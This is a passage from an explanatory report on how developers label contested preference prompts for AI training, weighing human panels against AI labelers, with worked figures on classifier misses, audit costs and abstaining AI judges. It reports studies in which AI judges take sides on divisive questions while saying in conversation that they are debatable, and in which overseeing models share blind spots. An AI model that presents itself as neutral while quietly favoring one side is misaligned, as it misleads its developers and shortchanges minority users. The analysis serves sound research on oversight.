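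The second stage used no human labelers. The team trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs and used it to filter the remaining public data. A pair stayed in if its original label agreed with this model and with either the AI labelers or the best reward model from the first stage. The filter is meant to resolve inconsistencies in the data, which the team attributes partly to conflicting preferences between groups of annotators. If the verified pairs favor the majority's view on some question, the filter will tend to remove labels that express the minority's view.

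An experimental version also put discarded pairs back with their labels reversed. Its average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong by the benchmarks' standards. The team cautions that it didn't verify these pairs rigorously and that some may contain unrepresentative judgments. It also acknowledges that annotators who follow a guideline for each pair may not capture minority preferences.

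### What the agreement figures measure

The team tested its AI labelers by having them relabel the human-verified pairs. In the most elaborate version, the labeler received up to eight similar pairs along with their human labels. The table shows how often each method matched the original human labels.

| Labeling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
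| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

Random guessing would match about half the labels, so AI alone was halfway between guessing and perfect agreement on objective pairs, but only about a quarter of the way there on subjective pairs. People without AI tools outperformed AI alone by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective pairs, which supports having people label the subjective pairs if the developer can't give the AI examples.

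When given examples, the AI labeler matched the original labels more often than people did, even on subjective pairs. For objective pairs, this suggests it was more accurate, provided the original labels were right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people working without tools, because the original annotators could use search engines and language models.

On subjective pairs, a match means only that the AI labeler made the same choice as a team of fewer than 20 people. If those annotators usually preferred talking to a child rather than imposing penalties, the retrieved examples would reflect that preference and the AI labeler would learn it. The figures don't measure how often the labeler would agree with other parents.

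High agreement can even mean that the labels are too uniform. Suppose the public splits 70 to 30 on each pair in a set, and the team's labels always favor the majority. A randomly chosen member of the public would match the team's labels 70% of the time. An AI labeler that matched them 84% of the time would give the minority's answer on only 16% of the pairs, about half as often as the public would.

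### Automatic checks and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Several recent pipelines combine automatic checks with AI graders that score responses during reinforcement learning, often without first collecting a preference label for each pair of responses. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a Chinese open model, describes a mixture of fixed rules, AI feedback and a reward model trained on people's preference labels. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on its successor, describes adding responses written by human experts as examples of good style.

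*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open model, divides tasks by whether a response can be verified. Fixed rules check logic, code and instruction following, while a model checks answers in science and engineering. For everything else, an AI judge estimates the chance that a response beats a fixed reference response. People can influence this judge through the preference data used to train it. The discipline prompt would go to the judge, as would requests for poems and other unverifiable tasks that don't involve a conflict of values.

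The developer also settled some questions of preference directly. The judge's score includes a penalty for length, although annotators often disagree about how much detail a response should give. Responses that make overconfident claims receive no reward. Both choices may suit most users, but they apply to every prompt the judge scores, even if some groups would have wanted a longer or bolder answer.

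The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) relies less on human labels. The developer, DeepSeek, uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the model in training grades its own responses against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. This needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", according to the report. The conventional reward model it replaces would have required many more. However, a model that grades its own responses may share their leanings. If it usually recommends talking things through, it may not detect what is missing from a set of responses that all do the same.

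Rubrics first appealed to developers for tasks where experts know what a correct answer contains. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing them on guidance from human experts or good substitutes, and giving factual correctness more weight than style. Developers have since extended them to tasks without a correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an AI judge for creative writing that follows a set of writing principles. Expert guidance is less helpful on contested prompts. A child psychologist can say which punishments are harmful, but parents can accept everything she says and still disagree about how strict to be.

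Suppose the rubric for the discipline prompt awards three points for safe advice, two for practical steps and one for avoiding penalties. Response A, which suggests an evening without television, gets five points, and response B, which suggests a talk about what happened, gets six. An accurate AI grader will always score B higher. If the developer deletes the last criterion, the responses tie. Whoever writes that criterion makes the choice that a panel would otherwise make, for every response the assistant writes to the prompt during training.

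A prompt classifier could therefore be useful even in a pipeline that no longer collects preference labels. It could mark the prompts whose rubrics need review by people with different values, and the developer could ask these reviewers which criteria to include and how to weight them. One review would cover all the responses to a prompt, so it could cost much less than having a panel label every pair. If the reviewers disagreed about the criterion on penalties, the developer could remove it or ask for a response that sets out both approaches.

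## How classification errors send contested prompts to AI labelers

Panels and reviewers can only help with prompts that reach them. If a classifier marks the discipline prompt as objective, an AI labeler chooses the preferred response, and later training steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

### What happens to a missed prompt

Suppose a developer's topic list doesn't include child discipline, and the classifier treats the prompt as an ordinary request for advice. The current model writes two responses. Response A suggests an evening without television, and response B suggests a talk about what happened. The AI labeler picks B. The developer checks this by reversing the order of the responses, and the labeler picks B again.

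The reward model then learns to score B higher. The same labeler has probably favored talking in other pairs about parenting, so a filter that looks for unusual labels leaves this one in. The reward model also does well on pairs held back from training, because the same labeler labeled those too. After training, the assistant nearly always recommends talking when a parent asks for advice. A mother who wanted a firm rule may complain, but her complaint looks like one person's preference.

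A false alarm is much easier to notice. If the classifier sends the prompt about boiling water to a panel and all four members choose the same response, the developer can see that the panel was probably unnecessary. So the developer regularly sees evidence that the classifier flags too many prompts, and hardly any that it flags too few. A developer who adjusts the cutoff based on this evidence will raise it, and the classifier will miss more contested prompts.

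### A classifier that is right 88.5% of the time

Suppose 15% of a developer's 100,000 prompts are contested. The classifier catches 80% of the contested prompts and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Contested | Not contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to a panel | 12,000 | 8,500 | 20,500 |
| Goes to the AI labeler | 3,000 | 76,500 | 79,500 |
| Total | 15,000 | 85,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier sorts 88,500 prompts correctly, an accuracy of 88.5%, but it sends 3,000 contested prompts to the AI labeler, 3.8% of the 79,500 that the AI labels. Accuracy is a poor measure of this error because most prompts aren't contested. A classifier that marked every prompt as objective would be right 85% of the time and miss all 15,000 contested prompts.

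The example is also optimistic about the classifier's accuracy. If the scores for contested and uncontested prompts follow normal curves of equal width, a classifier needs an AUROC of about 0.93 to match it. The best result on chatbot preferences so far is close to 0.65. Under the same assumption, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.65 that wrongly flagged 10% of uncontested prompts would catch only about 23% of the contested ones and miss about 11,500.

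An overall catch rate can hide a much lower rate for one group. Suppose 3,000 of the 15,000 contested prompts matter mainly to a small religious minority, and the classifier catches only 40% of these, missing 1,800. If it catches 90% of the other 12,000, the overall rate is still 80%, but the classifier misses the minority's prompts six times as often as the rest. This could easily happen to a classifier trained on past annotators' votes, since a small group casts few of them.

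A miss does harm when the two responses differ in a way that divides people. If both responses to the discipline prompt recommend talking, the label can't favor one approach over the other, so the miss does no harm.

### Why the AI labeler gives no warning

Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges call ties on pairs that divide people little more often than on other pairs, if at all, though a developer might expect them to hesitate. The table shows how often their judge named a winner, including on the pairs with the strongest disagreement and on those that most people called a tie.

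| How annotators judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| They preferred different responses | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They significantly preferred opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Most of them called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

In the last row, the judge named a winner less often when most people thought the responses were about equally good, so it can detect some ties. But it named a winner slightly more often when people had strong, opposite preferences than when they agreed. The judge seems to respond to how much two responses differ, not to whether people disagree about which is better.

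Reward models follow the same pattern. The team trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, and its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they were strongly divided and 0.86 when most called a tie.

The judges also tended to take the same side. Among the most divisive WildBench prompts, the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying response in every dispute the team found over whether to comply. When annotators disagreed about two refusals and only one encouraged the user to seek professional help, the judge chose that one 77% of the time.

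A model can take sides as a judge even if it gives neutral answers in conversation. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on about 900 questions without a consensus, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models often said a question was debatable when asked directly. The researchers then had each model argue both sides and asked another copy of the same model to pick the better argument or declare a tie. All five models were less neutral as judges. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, the judges tended to favor "no".

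Some of these verdicts may reflect the quality of the arguments, which the judges considered along with the position taken. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. Still, a developer can't establish that an AI labeler is neutral about child discipline by asking for its opinion.

*Artificial Hivemind* measured how closely AI scores follow human ratings when people disagree. In its Infinity-Chat data, 25 people rated each of 750 responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation between AI scores and the average human rating for all responses and for those whose ratings had the highest entropy.

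| Source of the scores | All 750 | 120 most divided | 60 most divided | 30 most divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 0.305 | 0.287 | 0.276 | 0.070 |
| Reward models | 0.330 | 0.292 | 0.175 | −0.073 |

The AI judges' correlation fell substantially only in the last column, which covers 30 of the 750 responses (4%). A correlation based on 30 responses can easily be off by 0.3. *Artificial Hivemind* also tried five other ways of selecting the most divided responses, and with one of them the judges' correlation on the 30 most divided (0.316) was about the same as on all 750. Part of the drop may occur because average ratings vary less among highly divided responses, which leaves less variation for an AI score to predict. For example, a response that half the raters give a 1 and half a 5 has an average of 3. The judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, and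 newer judges may do better.

Even if the drop is real, a developer needs many human ratings per response to detect it. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation. An AI judge's two-way verdicts matched the most common human label 80% of the time when three or four people chose it, and 75.5% when only two did. A developer who saw only the average match rate would have no reason to suspect that people disagreed on some items.

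### Checks with the same blind spots

The developer could have a second model recheck the prompts that the classifier didn't flag, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models share an error. Applied to missed contested prompts, it is

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

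where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose both models miss 20% of the 15,000 contested prompts. If their misses were independent, 600 prompts would get past both. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those values, about 1,460 and 1,220 prompts would get past both. Choosing the second model from another family helps, but much less than independence would.

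The correlations come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations to judge whether factual claims were true. Pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within families). With another type of classifier, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. Errors on contested prompts could be more correlated if the models have learned the same side of a dispute.

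Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided only as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel on all three datasets. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar.

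Other checks fail because the disagreement has already been removed from the data. Zhang and colleagues note that the original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement. A classifier trained on that version would lack the pairs most important for its training.

Some quality measures even reward an AI judge for overriding a minority. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, calculates the average share of three annotators who give the most common verdict. It then replaces one annotator with an AI judge and counts an increase in that average as evidence that the judge can resolve disagreements and "align with the majority opinion". Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the public splits 70 to 30. Three randomly chosen people would score 79% on average. Replacing one of them with a judge that always sides with the majority would raise the score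 to 83%, only because the judge never votes with the 30%.

Standard test sets have a similar problem. Radharapu and colleagues point out that RewardBench and other benchmarks for AI judges typically treat the majority's choice as the correct answer. If 70% of parents prefer response A, a labeler that always picks A gets a perfect score, and that score doesn't show that 30% of parents would object.

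### What the two errors cost

A false alarm costs the developer the price of an unnecessary panel. A miss saves that money but leaves a contested choice to the AI labeler. Let q be the probability that a prompt is contested, P the price of a panel, M the price of an AI label and L the cost of a miss. Sending the prompt to people costs P. Sending it to the AI labeler costs M plus, on average, qL. People are the cheaper choice when

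P < M + qL, or q > (P − M) / L

The developer should send a prompt to people when the probability that it is contested exceeds the extra cost of human labeling divided by the cost of a miss. With the $4 panel and one-cent AI label from the earlier example, the extra cost is $3.99.

| Cost of one miss | Send to people when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| $5 | 80% |
| $20 | 20% |
| $100 | 4% |
| $400 | 1% |

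A yes-or-no classifier doesn't give a probability for each prompt, but the developer can use the share of contested prompts in each stream instead. In the worked example, 59% of the flagged prompts and 3.8% of the others are contested. Paying for panels on the flagged prompts is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about $7, and leaving the rest to the AI labeler makes sense if a miss costs less than about $106. A developer who follows the classifier is therefore acting, perhaps unknowingly, as if a miss costs between $7 and $106.

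The formula holds only if a panel always prevents the harm. If the panel prevents it in only a share s of cases, the threshold becomes (P − M) / (sL). Four randomly chosen people include at least one member of a 20% minority 59% of the time. If the panel helps only in those cases, the threshold for a miss that costs $20 rises from 20% to 34%, so a poorly chosen panel weakens the financial case for using people.

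L is the hardest number to estimate. One mislabeled pair among 100,000 has almost no effect, but 1,000 labels that all favor the same approach to child discipline could determine what an assistant tells every parent. Misses therefore do more harm when they concentrate on one subject than when the same number are spread over unrelated subjects. The developer is also likely to set L too low, because it pays for the panels while users bear most of the harm from a miss.

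Nakamura and colleagues also treat a miss as the worse error, in a different task. They estimate how common a feature is in a set of texts and report a range that allows for ambiguous cases. Calling a clear text ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, whereas missing an ambiguous text can make it too narrow. They therefore advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever another classification is defensible. Following this advice for preference labels without regard to cost would send a large share of prompts to human labelers.

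### Random audits of unflagged prompts

The most direct way to find misses is to have people label a random sample of the prompts that the classifier didn't flag. Suppose they label 300 and find none contested. If the true rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 1%. The developer can then be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged prompts are contested. With 79,500 unflagged prompts, there could still be nearly 800 misses.

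In the worked example, where the rate is 3.8%, an audit of 300 prompts would find about 11 contested ones, and each would represent 265 prompts in the full stream. With 25 people labeling each prompt at $1 per label, the audit would cost $7,500, compared with $82,000 for panels on all the flagged prompts.

The developer has to audit a random sample of prompts, because auditing only those on which several AI labelers disagreed would miss the ones where they all favored the same side. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a random sample of texts and only then concentrating on those where models disagree.

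An audit also finds only disagreements among the people on its panel. In the example, 1,800 of the 3,000 misses matter mainly to the religious minority. A panel without members of that minority might recognize only the other 1,200, find four or five contested prompts instead of 11, and estimate the rate at 1.5%. If only the minority would dissent on the missed prompts, the panel could find none. The 1% bound would then be mathematically correct but would not account for the minority's disagreements.

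Careless votes cause the opposite problem. If 5% of votes are slips and the developer counts a prompt as contested when three of 25 people dissent, the audit will wrongly flag about 37 of the 289 uncontested prompts, more than three times the number of real cases. The developer would have to question the dissenters or have them vote again before drawing conclusions.

A random sample can also miss a whole subject. If 200 of the 79,500 prompts were about disciplining children, nearly half of samples of 300 would contain none of them. Even when a sample includes one, the panel may agree because both responses recommend talking to the child, so auditors also need response pairs that express different values.

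### Catch rates for each group

Reporting the catch rate separately for each group would reveal the gap between 40% and 90% in the example. To measure these rates, the developer needs prompts that are known to be contested and to matter to a particular group. A random audit would find only 11 contested prompts, about seven of which would matter mainly to the minority. That is too few, and because all 11 come from the unflagged stream, the developer can't use them to work out how many others the classifier caught.

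A developer can collect more contested prompts by asking members of the group for questions on which they disagree with people around them, much as PRISM did with its participants. If a classifier caught 20 of 50 such prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would be about 26% to 54%, which is imprecise but clearly below 80%. The developer could then add the subjects of the missed prompts to the topic list.

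The result may be too favorable, because people asked for contested questions may think of obvious ones like abortion before everyday ones like disciplining a child. The developer also has to know which groups to ask. A developer who hasn't thought of religion as relevant to parenting advice won't calculate a catch rate for religious parents.

### AI judges that abstain

Another remedy is to let the AI labeler decline to answer. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a judge that gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough. In their main experiments, they prompted a model five times, with a different set of five example judgments each time, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each response. If the five runs disagreed, confidence was low. They used about 500 human-labeled pairs to find the lowest confidence at which the judge would still agree with people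 at a chosen rate.

Pairs below this threshold go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and a pair gets no verdict if no model's confidence meets its threshold. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade of models judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

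The human labels determine what this method guarantees. When several people had labeled a pair, Jung and colleagues used the majority's choice. If 70% of parents prefer response A, a judge that picks A counts as agreeing with people, even if the other 30% strongly object. A label from one randomly chosen parent would contradict the judge 30% of the time. With a target of 90% agreement, pairs like this could then make up at most a third of those the judge accepted, even if it matched the labels on every other pair. Developers who use this method to protect minorities should therefore calibrate it on individual labels instead of majority votes.

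Later methods have the same general aim. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second averages 0.6, which counts as very uncertain. The researchers excluded ties and counted a judgment as an error when it didn't match the human-preferred response. With a limit of 10% on errors, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted judgments were wrong. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) adds a trained confidence estimator to the cascade, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has the judge narrow the candidates to a shortlist before choosing. Both also measure success by agreement with a human choice.

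Abstaining also doesn't ensure that a person sees the pair. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) concerns whether answers are correct. Its judge, when uncertain, searches the web and then flags the case for human review, but the researchers did not implement the review. A developer who wants contested pairs to reach a panel has to add that step.

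### Value conflict or the judge's own uncertainty

An abstaining judge reports how unsure it is, which isn't the same as how much people disagree. The two coincide in only some cases.

| Pair of responses | Judge's likely confidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two boiling points for water, one of them wrong | High | The judge labels the pair correctly |
| Two attempts at a difficult proof | Low | The judge abstains, although an expert could settle it |
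| A penalty or a talk, when the judge has no leaning | Low | The judge abstains, and a panel can label the pair |
| A penalty or a talk, when the judge favors talking | High | The judge labels a contested pair |

Some evidence links the judge's abstentions to disagreement among people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of a set of Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 81.5% of people chose the more popular response when the judge abstained, compared with 90.2% when it gave a verdict. But the levels of agreement in the two groups overlapped a great deal. If agreement followed normal curves with the spreads they report, a random pair on which the judge abstained would divide people more than a random pair it judged only about 64% of the time, which is about as good as the reward models that predict annotator disagreement.

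Other studies also find a link between models' confidence and human agreement, though its strength varies. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence when human graders of students' work agreed and when they disagreed. One model's confidence fell from 0.909 when graders agreed to 0.833 when they disagreed, but another's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that human agreement rose with confidence for two of three models on one dataset, but the results were less consistent on another.

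The answer options a developer gives the judge may matter too. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say", and they tended to hesitate on the same kinds of question as human annotators. Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o stayed neutral more often when the prompt offered neutrality as an option. A developer could add an answer such as "reasonable people disagree", but the judges in Radharapu and colleagues' study took sides more often than they did in conversation, even with ties allowed.

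A judge's stated confidence can be badly wrong. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from short descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting, and 15 when it contained enough for almost perfect predictions. The model also predicted how 100 annotators had divided over each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its confidence averaged above 90, but its errors were about three times as large as random variation between annotators would explain.

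Lail recommends using expert labels where a judge is ignorant rather than where experts disagree, because more labels reduce ignorance but can't remove a disagreement. This is nearly the opposite of sending contested prompts to people. The advice makes sense if the goal is to estimate how a group would divide. Once a developer knows that parents split 70 to 30, asking 100 more adds little, and the developer wouldn't need a panel if an AI labeler recorded that split accurately. But a developer who hasn't asked any parents doesn't know that they disagree, and the predictions in Lail's experiment were too inaccurate to replace asking them.

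Abstention is also an expensive way to find contested prompts that the classifier missed. If a judge abstained on 37% of the 79,500 unflagged prompts, as the cascade did on Chatbot Arena pairs, about 29,000 more prompts would go to panels at a cost of $117,000. If these included half of the 3,000 missed prompts, the developer would pay about $78 for each one found. The judge would still label the other 1,500 with high confidence, so those labels would probably be the most one-sided in the dataset.
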